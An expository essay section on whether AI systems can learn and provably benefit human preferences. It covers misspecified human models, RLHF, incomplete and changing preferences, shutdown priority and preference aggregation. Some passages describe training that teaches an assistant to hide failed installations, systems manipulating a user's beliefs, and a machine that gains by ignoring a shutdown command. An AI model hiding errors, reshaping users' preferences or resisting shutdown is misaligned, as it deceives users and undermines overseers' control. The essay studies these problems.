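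### Cake, salad and habit

Real people make mistakes, so most researchers use the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, which appeared earlier in the off-switch game. A person chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(V(A) − V(B)))),

where V is the value of an option to her and λ is her rationality (one divided by the β of the off-switch game), so a larger λ means fewer mistakes.

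Suppose Anna picks cake over salad at lunch 88% of the time. The natural logarithm of her odds, ln(0.88/0.12), is about 2. Under the noisy-choice model, these log-odds equal λ × (V(cake) − V(salad)), where λ is her rationality. The robot can therefore infer this product from her lunches, but not λ or the difference in value separately, and rules other than the noisy-choice model also fit the same lunches.

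| Assumed rule | λ | Added by habit | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 1 | 0 | Cake by 2 |
| Very reliable | 4 | 0 | Cake by 0.5 |
| Unreliable | 0.1 | 0 | Cake by 20 |
| Weak habit | 1 | 1 | Cake by 1 |
| Strong habit | 1 | 3 | Salad by 1 |
| Tends to pick the worse option | −1 | 0 | Salad by 2 |

Not knowing λ does little harm if λ is positive and the same for all of Anna's choices, because an error in λ then scales all her values by the same factor and doesn't change their order. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the noisy-choice model is robust to any such error.

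The noise in Anna's choices is even useful. If she always picked cake, the robot would learn only that she prefers it. Because she occasionally picks salad, the robot can also infer how strong that preference is compared with her others. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

Habit misleads the robot much more. Suppose Anna has walked to the cake counter for years, and this adds 3 to her log-odds of choosing cake, whatever she values. Then λ × (V(cake) − V(salad)) + 3 = 2, and if λ is 1, she values salad more by 1. A robot that leaves out habit will conclude the opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that the noisy-choice model is guaranteed to find the best action only if the person's real rule always makes the best action the most likely one. Even the weak habit in the table violates this condition, because it would still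 make cake the more likely choice if salad were better by 0.5. In that row the robot brings the right dish only because Anna prefers cake, though by less than the robot thinks. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no misspecification.

More data can make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that cake is better by 2 and that salad is better by 1, both with λ = 1 and no habit. After ten lunches with nine cakes, the evidence favours cake by about 7,000 to 1. The robot could also watch Anna at a new canteen, where she might pick salad 73% of the time. That would fit the strong habit if it didn't carry over from the old canteen, but Anna might also prefer cake and not want strangers to see her eating it.

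### Any preferences fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. They assume the machine knows her behaviour π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise. It then has to find p and R such that p(R) = π.

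The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p ignore the reward function and always produce π. So without some assumption about the planner, the machine can't rule out any preferences. Watching the person in more situations won't help, because the machine is already given π, which specifies what she would do in all of them.

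Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever a machine in this position does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much value as the worst behaviour could lose under any reward function. They compare their own theorem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot alone establish what ought to be.

The most troublesome alternative attributes to a person the exact opposite of her true preferences. Let −p be a planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel, so −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. If Anna loves coffee and chooses competently, her behaviour also fits someone who hates coffee and reliably picks what she likes least.

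A theorem can't guarantee benefit to both of these people, because any action that leaves Anna better off under R than she would be without a robot leaves her worse off under −R. The proof needs an assumption that excludes −R, and that assumption can't come from her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

The obvious reply is to apply Occam's razor. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Similarly, the hypothesis that Anna carefully does the opposite of what she wants seems needlessly complicated.

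Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any planner and reward function that fit Anna together generate her behaviour π, so the pair can't be much simpler than π. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than π.

| Planner | Reward function | What Anna supposedly wants |
|---|---|---|
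| Ignores the rewards and produces π | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Anna does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Anna does, 0 for anything else | To avoid everything she does |

All three are nearly as short as the shortest possible explanation. Reversing Anna's real preferences also leaves the explanation about as simple, since a program needs very little extra code to insert two minus signs. The problem remains even if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

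Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than these absurd ones. A sensible account has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to label such effects as errors, and the labels aren't part of the behaviour. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and a person's own view changes over time.

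Suppose Anna's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, an absurd account of it takes 1,000,100, and the sensible account takes 1,010,000. A simplicity prior typically halves an account's probability for each extra bit. The sensible account is 9,900 bits longer than the absurd one, so the prior would favour the absurd account by 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ to 1, a number with nearly 3,000 digits.

The result about reversed preferences doesn't need the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out simplicity strongly favouring either R or −R. It shows only that their complexities differ by at most a fixed number of bits, and even a ten-bit difference would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1. However, the proof doesn't ensure that simplicity favours the right one, and complexity depends partly on the choice of programming language.

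Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Russell's principle that behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences can work only for a machine that already has some of these assumptions.

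### How much do small errors matter?

Any human model the designers write down will be at least slightly wrong, so they need to know whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the preferences the machine infers. Two groups of researchers have reached nearly opposite answers.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if both rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, if one ranking is the reverse of the other. They prove that no error in the discount, or about the effects of actions, is small enough to guarantee a distance safely below 0.5, which they consider very large.

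In the kettle example, suppose the robot's estimate of Anna's discount is 0.90 when the true value is 0.91. The robot may settle on a reward function in which Φ is 1,000 for a hot kettle, because the added terms cancel at 0.90. Boiling the kettle then gives a reward of 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, and making the coffee gives 10 − 1,000 = −990.

| Discount | Value of making coffee | Value of leaving the kettle cold |
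|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 900 − 0.90 × 990 = 9 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 900 − 0.91 × 990 = −0.9 | 0 |

A reward function that fits Anna's behavior perfectly with a discount factor of 0.90 implies that she should never make coffee if the factor is 0.91. Researchers' estimates of how people discount the future differ by much more than 0.01.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with preferences, almost identical behaviour can come from almost opposite reward functions. If Anna picks cake 50.1% of the time, the noisy-choice model implies that she prefers cake, and at 49.9% it implies that she prefers salad. The theorem's measure of distance between reward functions ignores how strong a preference is, so mistaking one preference for the other may do little harm. If λ is 1, Anna would lose only 0.004 in reward by getting the wrong dish. But if she chooses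 almost at random, with λ at 0.001, the same percentages imply a difference of 4, so she may have a preference that matters even when her choices look indifferent.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a worst case for learning preferences from behaviour. For any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, it shows how to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the machine's model predicts but whose preferences the machine gets badly wrong. This person departs from the model only at the actions the machine happened to observe. In the paper's example, a person with one extreme preference gives a billion times the expected weight to a tiny interval around the observed action. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, who are optimistic about learning preferences this way, argue that such people are unlikely to exist.

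Their main theorem excludes these cases. Write θ for the numbers that describe the person's true preferences and θ̂ for the machine's estimate. Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the real behaviour, on average over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined to choose it. If the condition holds, halving D halves the largest possible error.

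Hong and colleagues also bound D for a wrong discount:

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the discount) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and real discounts. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discounts of 0.90 and 0.91, this gives about 11, which would allow the real and assumed behaviour to have almost nothing in common. So the bound does shrink to zero with the error, but it says little until the error is tiny.

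The two groups disagree because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of preferences fits the data best, which rules out the kettle with Φ at 1,000. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which it fails. Skalse and Abate accept that designers might escape some of their results by restricting the reward functions the machine considers, but the designers would have to be sure they had not excluded the true one.

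Hong and colleagues' experiments support their optimism. In a grid world, simulated people chose between a safe square worth 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value. Some underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and others were short-sighted. In another task, based on the game Lunar Lander, the machine had to infer where a pilot wanted to land. Ten real people flew the lander and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tested human models ranging from near-perfect flying to this imitation. In every test, a more accurate human model gave a better estimate of what the person wanted, with no sudden failures.

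These tasks were much easier than learning what a person wants from life. In each one, the machine had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved the lander model by mixing in the correct answer, which a real designer wouldn't know.

### People who see only part of what happened

A human model also has to describe what the person knows. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers have used RLHF for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If the people see everything and follow the noisy-choice model with a known λ, unlimited comparisons reveal the value of every possible course of events up to a constant, which is all the system needs to act optimally.

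Now suppose an assistant tries to install some software and fails. The failed installation is worth −4 to the user, and leaving her computer alone is worth 0. If she sees the error message, she rates the result at −4. If the assistant hides the message, she thinks there is a 90% chance that it did nothing, so she rates the result at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. With λ at 1, she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 97% of the time, though both are really worth −4. Training then rewards the assistant for hiding errors. Her 90% estimate may have been accurate at first, but once the assistant has learned to hide errors, the absence of a message usually means a failure.

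Lang and colleagues prove that if this kind of training leads to worse behaviour than full observation would, the system has at least one of two faults. It makes its results look better than they are, or it gives up real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the screen with unnecessary logs. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the user.

A designer who knew exactly what the user believed could correct for some of this. The designer could work out from the user's ratings that silence is worth −0.4 to her on average. But the ratings would equally fit a user who values an untouched computer at −10 and a hidden failure at 86, because 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 86 is also −0.4. Lang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears in some cases but in others is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results. In their small experiments, modelling what the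 person could see improved performance.

### Can cognitive science supply the assumptions?

Supporters of the programme can answer that psychologists have already measured habits, short-sightedness and many other biases, which designers could build into the human model. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that this would be worthwhile. When the robot knew which bias a simulated person had, the bias sometimes made it harder to learn what the person wanted and sometimes made it easier. Wrongly assuming the noisy-choice model impaired the robot's learning much more than the differences between biases did. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A robot using the noisy-choice model would infer that the small reward must be nearly as good to that person as the larger one.

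The simulations show the value of a correct model, but the researchers could supply one because they had invented the people. Before psychologists studying Anna could find that habit adds 3 to her log-odds, they would have to decide that her attachment to the cake counter is an error and not part of what she wants. Asking people doesn't always settle such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

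Evidence from inside a person's head might reveal what they want better than their behaviour does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is playing very confidently, and she stays in. She may be doing so because she wants the money and thinks her cards will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks his confidence means he has the better hand. If we could read her thoughts like a computer program, we could see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob. But we would need further assumptions to tell which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

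### Can a machine combine several kinds of evidence?

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a single way to interpret everything from demonstrations and comparisons to pushing a robot away or turning it off. They treat each as a choice that the person makes, often implicitly, because of its expected reward. Suppose Anna usually picks cake, but tells her robot that she wishes she ate more salad and asks it to stop bringing dessert. If the robot allows that she may pick cake out of habit, it can combine this evidence and conclude that she probably values salad more.

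Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence reduces ambiguity if each can distinguish some preferences that the other can't. They also find that most sources from the same environment seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity. Evidence from several environments looks more promising.

But speech and gestures are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them. If Anna talks about salad only because she thinks she ought to, her remarks will mislead a robot that takes them literally. Combining sources corrects an error only if the sources don't share it. If they do, the robot becomes more confident in the error. The robot also has to know what Anna was choosing between. If the canteen had run out of salad, her choosing cake doesn't show that she prefers it to salad. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about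 the available options were sometimes catastrophic.

### Does a machine need to know everything?

A waiter can serve people well without knowing their life goals. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point formally: most of the data sources they study leave some ambiguity about what people want, but a machine can still find the best behaviour in the same environment. A theorem of benefit requires even less, because the robot only has to find an action that leaves Anna no worse off under every reward function it can't rule out.

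Suppose the robot brings her both cake and salad at no cost to her. In every row of the cake table, she is no worse off than she was at the canteen, where she had the same choice. But if she has the strong habit, she still takes cake 88% of the time and misses the salad she values more. Bringing only salad would then be better for her, but it would harm her in the rows where she prefers cake. Asking her might reveal which she prefers, if the robot knows how to interpret her answer.

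This approach still depends on an assumption that excludes the reversed preferences. It is also least reliable for the machines that worry Russell most. A drinks robot works in a kitchen where Anna has made thousands of choices. A far more capable machine could put her in situations that no one has ever faced, where reward functions that implied all the same choices in the kitchen may imply completely different ones.

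## Do people have settled preferences that a theorem could refer to?

In the assistance game, Anna has a single θ that ranks every pair of outcomes and never changes. A real person may have no such ranking for a robot to find. She may be unable to rank some options, and what she wants may change, sometimes because of the robot. Even if she had a complete and permanent ranking, satisfying it might not make her better off.

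### Two careers and a small pay rise

Suppose Anna could become a nurse or a musician and, after long thought, prefers neither. The hospital then raises its offer by £500 a year. She prefers the better-paid nursing job to the original one, but still doesn't prefer it to music. If she had valued the two careers equally, the extra money would have made her prefer nursing. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this a preferential gap, where neither option is better but the two aren't equally good.

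No single utility function can represent a preferential gap, because it would have to give each career a number. If one number were higher, Anna would prefer that career, and if the numbers were equal, £500 would put nursing ahead. Economists call preferences with such gaps incomplete, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people.

Two utility functions together can represent Anna's position.

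| | Security | Creative freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 3 | 8 |
| Nursing | 8 | 3 |
| Nursing with the pay rise | 8.1 | 3 |

She prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good in both columns and better in one. The pay rise therefore improves nursing without making her prefer it to music.

Some decision theorists argue that gaps like this are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. Anna could swap the better-paid nursing job for music, then swap music for nursing at the original salary. She doesn't object to either swap, but together they leave her £500 a year worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down.

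A theorem of benefit would permit both swaps if it guaranteed only that each of the robot's actions leaves Anna with something no worse than she had. If she has one utility function, a series of such steps can never add up to a loss. If her preferences have gaps, it can, so the theorem would have to cover the whole series or forbid any loss in either column. Forbidding any loss would block the swaps, but it would also stop the robot from helping a nurse who had decided to try music.

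### What happens when people are forced to choose

RLHF comparisons usually force a person to pick one of two answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study how this affects the off-switch result. They assume that a person forced to choose between incomparable options weighs her utilities slightly differently each time. If Anna's weight on security averages 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, she picks nursing over music about 69% of the time. She always picks nursing with the pay rise over nursing without it, because that choice involves no trade-off.

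Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine assuming a single utility function will model a perfectly rational person of this kind as error-prone. It will conclude that Anna slightly prefers nursing and often chooses wrongly. If it is also certain of her utility function, it will never wait for her decision, as in the off-switch game, and would send off the nursing application.

One proposal is to let people answer that they can't choose, and to have the machine learn several utility functions. If the person is rational, waiting for her decision is then provably never dominated, which means that no other action is clearly better.

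This guarantee is weaker than the original one. Suppose Anna is a musician, and the robot can either wait, which leaves her in music, or act, which makes her a nurse. Neither result is better, so acting isn't dominated either. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot takes no action in such cases, but this needs an extra rule that favours the status quo. Their repair also fails if Anna makes real mistakes and the robot is certain of her utilities, since waiting is then always dominated.

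### A command that outranks every task

The same paper argues that a machine should give a shutdown command strict priority over its tasks. In its model, each action gets one score for the task and another for whether the machine shuts down. The human's preferences about tasks don't depend on her preferences about shutdown, so the two scores are added together. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the machine can then respect both "shut down" and "stay on" only if the shutdown score depends on which command she gave.

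It is hard to decide how much a machine should value obeying a command. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, a machine with eleven tasks left gains more by ignoring the command. Raising the value of obedience only raises the number of tasks at which disobeying gains more. An infinite value would make the machine useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so it couldn't rank a good plan above a bad one.

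Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The machine compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, so no number of completed tasks can make up for one disobeyed command. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because they lack a property of ordinary numbers, that enough copies of any small gain will exceed any large one.

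The word "requires" in the paper's title is too strong for this part, because a large enough finite bonus works as well as strict priority if the tasks' total value has a known limit, as in Nayebi's weighted sum. Strict priority also has a drawback, which a commenter raised against Nayebi's ranking of objectives. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot whose top priority is never to kill might refuse to drive at all, since every trip carries some risk. They think shutdown is easier because the command is clear and its consequences are easier to model. In their model, the machine simply chooses whether to shut down, so there is no risk to weigh. They leave how to build such a machine to future work.

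### When the machine can change what people want

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls changing preferences an important open problem. Designers need to know how a machine should decide for someone whose preferences change, and how to keep the machine from changing those preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, puts both questions into one mathematical model.

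In the assistance game, actions change the state of the world, s, and never θ. In the new model they can change both, according to a transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which gives the chance of each new state s′ and new preferences θ′ after the machine takes action a. Here θ includes everything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to one θ and bad according to another.

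In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which is worth 0. Bob initially scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at 100. The value of showing him conspiracy theories for ten rounds therefore depends on which preferences are used to score it.

| Preferences used | Calculation | Total |
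|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 | 800 |
| Those he has at the end | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |
| Those he had at the start | 10 × (−100) | −1,000 |

A system that maximises either of the first two totals will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he will end up glad that it did. Better data about Bob wouldn't settle which total to use, because the example already fully specifies his preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single way of behaving is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

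Making the system less far-sighted might avoid this. If outcomes are judged by Bob's preferences at each moment, influencing him only breaks even after two rounds and produces a net gain from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If a person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. But short-sightedness creates other problems. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one that looks further ahead may avoid it because users eventually stop trusting the recommendations.

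### Scoring by the original preferences

The obvious solution in Bob's case is to use his initial preferences. Developers do something similar when they learn a reward function once and then train a system to maximise it.

But people also change their preferences for good reasons. Suppose that when Anna buys her robot, roast beef is worth 8 to her and lentils 2. She later becomes a vegetarian, so beef is now worth −10 and lentils 6. A robot that uses her original preferences keeps serving beef. Under a theorem based on those preferences, each beef dinner would count as a benefit of 8, even though Anna now finds it worse than no dinner.

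The system would also have a reason to prevent such changes. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he began to doubt them, it would try to restore his belief. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Relearning his preferences every year might not help, since by then he may endorse the ones the system has preserved.

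This rule also does not remove the incentive to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that uses his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 under his new preferences.

One compromise is to average Anna's old and new preferences. If both count equally, beef scores −1 and lentils 4, so the robot serves lentils. If her old preferences get more than about 73% of the weight, it serves beef. Russell refers readers to Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020) on how to decide for people whose preferences change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Pettigrew on the difficulty of weighting a person's past, present and future selves. Until someone chooses the weights, "Anna is better off"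 has no definite meaning, so no theorem can prove it.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

| Objective | Preferences it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
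| Initial | Those the person starts with | Lock-in, and possibly lasting misery |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives no credit for helping someone to improve on them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at each moment, but the machine may not alter how they develop | Often leaves the machine little it can do |
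| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Permits clickbait and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", is the closest to Russell's original definition of benefit. The machine must do at least as well as inaction according to every θ that the person could come to have:

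expected reward under θ with the machine ≥ expected reward under θ with inaction, for every such θ.

Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one θ without making things worse for another. This allows a tutor to influence a student, as long as none of the student's possible selves would object.

A theorem based on ParetoUD would justify the claim that a person is better off, or at least no worse off, without anyone having to decide which self counts. But in Bob's case, the only policy that satisfies ParetoUD is to do nothing. The rule also gives a veto to selves that might exist only if the machine created them. For example, the system couldn't show Bob fact-checks he would enjoy if the conspiracy theorist he could become would hate them.

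Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead suggest making the machine's own preferences incomplete. A robot that scores 10 for each tea request it fulfils and 5 for each coffee request, and adds up its scores over the year, has a reason to talk Anna into asking for tea. Under their proposal, the robot would compare two futures only if Anna makes the same requests at the same times in both. It would still make each drink as well as it could, but it would have no preference about what she asks for. They say it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

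### Which preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who, for health reasons, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

If we measure benefit by what people choose, the assistant has to decide which of Alice's two instructions counts. It could instead consider what she would choose if she were better informed and had thought more carefully. If she wants fast food only because she has misread a blood test, the assistant should point this out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution, because preferences can change for reasons other than new information. Someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better changes what they value, but their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

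A third measure is what is good for Alice, regardless of what she wants. It could explain why satisfying preferences is sometimes not enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. A person in oppressive conditions may come to want very little, and a machine could satisfy that person's preferences without improving their life much. But a machine that acted on its own view of what is good for Alice could override both of her instructions.

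Most AI developers and researchers do not distinguish people's preferences from their values. According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026), most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a substitute.

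### Norms for the machine's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that none of these preferences should be the basic target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and a ranking alone doesn't record those reasons. Expected utility theory describes how an agent can satisfy its preferences but offers little guidance on which preferences are acceptable. When preferences are incomplete or change over time, they don't determine what the machine should do.

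They propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. With Alice, that might mean reminding her of her earlier request and then letting her decide. They do not object to reward functions in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality. They also point out that people who rate chatbots already judge something narrower than their overall preferences, such as how well an answer follows instructions.

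The choice of measure determines what a theorem of benefit would say.

| Measure | What the theorem would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What people choose | They get more of what they pick | Whether the machine, an addiction or oppression shaped the choice |
| What they would choose if informed | They get more of what they would want after learning and reflection | What they would want, which nobody can observe directly |
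| What is good for them | Their lives go better according to a stated theory of welfare | Whether the theory is right, and whether they accept it |
| Norms for the machine's role | The machine meets the agreed standards | Whether meeting them leaves people better off |

Basing the theorem on norms would change it most, because it would then prove only that the assistant meets certain standards. Proving benefit would require a further premise that meeting those standards makes people's lives better. An honest, respectful assistant that gives bad advice might meet every standard and still leave Alice worse off. But the theorem could still apply when Alice has no settled preference, as long as the standards cover that case.

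### Can preferences include everything that matters?

A supporter of Russell's approach can reply that the critics define preferences too narrowly. Under Russell's broad definition, Alice can prefer a future in which she decides for herself to order the fast food to one in which a machine manipulates her into eating the same meal. She can also prefer futures in which people keep their promises or treat each other fairly. A utility function over whole futures can therefore count autonomy and fairness as part of benefit.

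People can have preferences about how an outcome comes about as well as about the outcome itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions over whole sequences of events can express these preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score changes in their own preferences might help to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation. If a person could say in advance how bad it would be for a system to change their preferences in a particular way, its designers could include that in the objective.

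However, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, allowing such a wide range of utility functions makes it even harder to identify the right one from behaviour. A utility function over whole futures still ranks every pair, so it can't represent Anna's lack of a ranking between her two careers. The designers would also still have to choose between Bob's objection to being converted and his approval of it afterwards.

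People with broad preferences can also get what they want without being better off. Suppose Anna is willing to die to save a stranger's child, and a robot helps her do it. The robot has produced a future that she ranks above the alternative, so a theorem based on her ranking would count this as a benefit to her. The robot may have acted rightly, but it is odd to say that it left Anna better off.

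## Whose benefit would be proved when people disagree?

Anna now shares her robot with a flatmate, Ben. In the evening it can play music or keep the flat quiet. Compared with quiet, music is worth 6 to her and −4 to him. If the robot waits for Anna's decision, the off-switch theorem guarantees that she never ends up below 0. The guarantee covers only the person who holds the switch, so Anna can allow the music and leave Ben with −4.

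Giving each of them a switch would protect both, but then the robot could do only what neither objects to. That might be enough for two flatmates, but when a machine affects millions of people, nearly everything it does makes someone worse off, so a guarantee for each person would leave it almost nothing to do. An alternative is a guarantee about the total benefit, which for the music is 2, even though Ben loses.

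### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a total in 1955. As Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets it out, the theorem concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. In one common form it has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The machine that acts for them also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
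- The machine prefers one lottery to another if at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. If everyone is indifferent, so is the machine.

It follows that the machine must maximise a weighted sum,

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where U₁ is the first person's utility function, w₁ is its weight, and every weight is positive.

Suppose a robot can either cook a dull dinner worth 1 to each of two flatmates, Anna and Ben, or toss a coin between Anna's favourite and Ben's, each worth 10 to one of them and 0 to the other. Anna and Ben both expect 5 from the coin, so both prefer it. A robot that cares only about whoever ends up worse off would still cook the dull dinner, because that person gets 1 from the dinner and 0 from the coin. A robot that maximises the sum would toss the coin, which gives a total of 10 rather than 2. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means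 for CEV* argues that an AI following any other rule can make a choice that is bad for every person it serves.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a geometric argument for a closely related result. Each way the machine could behave is a point on a graph, with Anna's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. The machine can choose at random between any two ways of behaving, so every point on the line between them is also available, and the region of available points has no dents. At any point on the region's edge where neither person can gain without the other losing, a straight line touches the region, and the slope of that line gives the two weights.

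*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, extends the assistance game to many people and has the robot maximise the sum of their payoffs, giving each person's payoff equal weight.

Harsanyi's premises don't require equal weights. A machine that gives Anna's utility a weight of 0.99 and Ben's 0.01 satisfies all of them. Critch also points out that maximising a weighted sum can leave a party with less than it would get if negotiations failed. So a machine can maximise the weighted sum perfectly and still leave some people worse off than they would be without the machine.

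The sum also ignores how benefits are spread. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot response worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. Multiplying utilities instead of adding them favours the even spread, since 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3. But by Harsanyi's theorem, a machine that maximises the product must break one of the theorem's three premises.

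### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Ben's utility function gives music −4 and quiet 0. Doubling his numbers gives music −8 and wouldn't change any of his choices, even between lotteries. But the total for music falls from 2 to −2, so the robot switches it off even though the flatmates' preferences haven't changed.

When a robot serves only one person, misjudging all her values by the same factor hardly matters, because their order stays the same. The factor does matter when the robot adds Anna's values to Ben's, and the robot can't tell from Ben's choices alone whether he is a reliable chooser with a mild preference or an erratic one with a strong preference.

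Designers can put everyone on a common scale, but they have to choose the scale. Here are Anna's and Ben's utilities for three dinners:

| | Curry | Pasta | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In one of their models, Fickinger's group assume each person's utilities add up to 1. Another common rule sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1.

| Scale | Total for curry | Total for pasta | Total for fish |
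|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's utilities add up to 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

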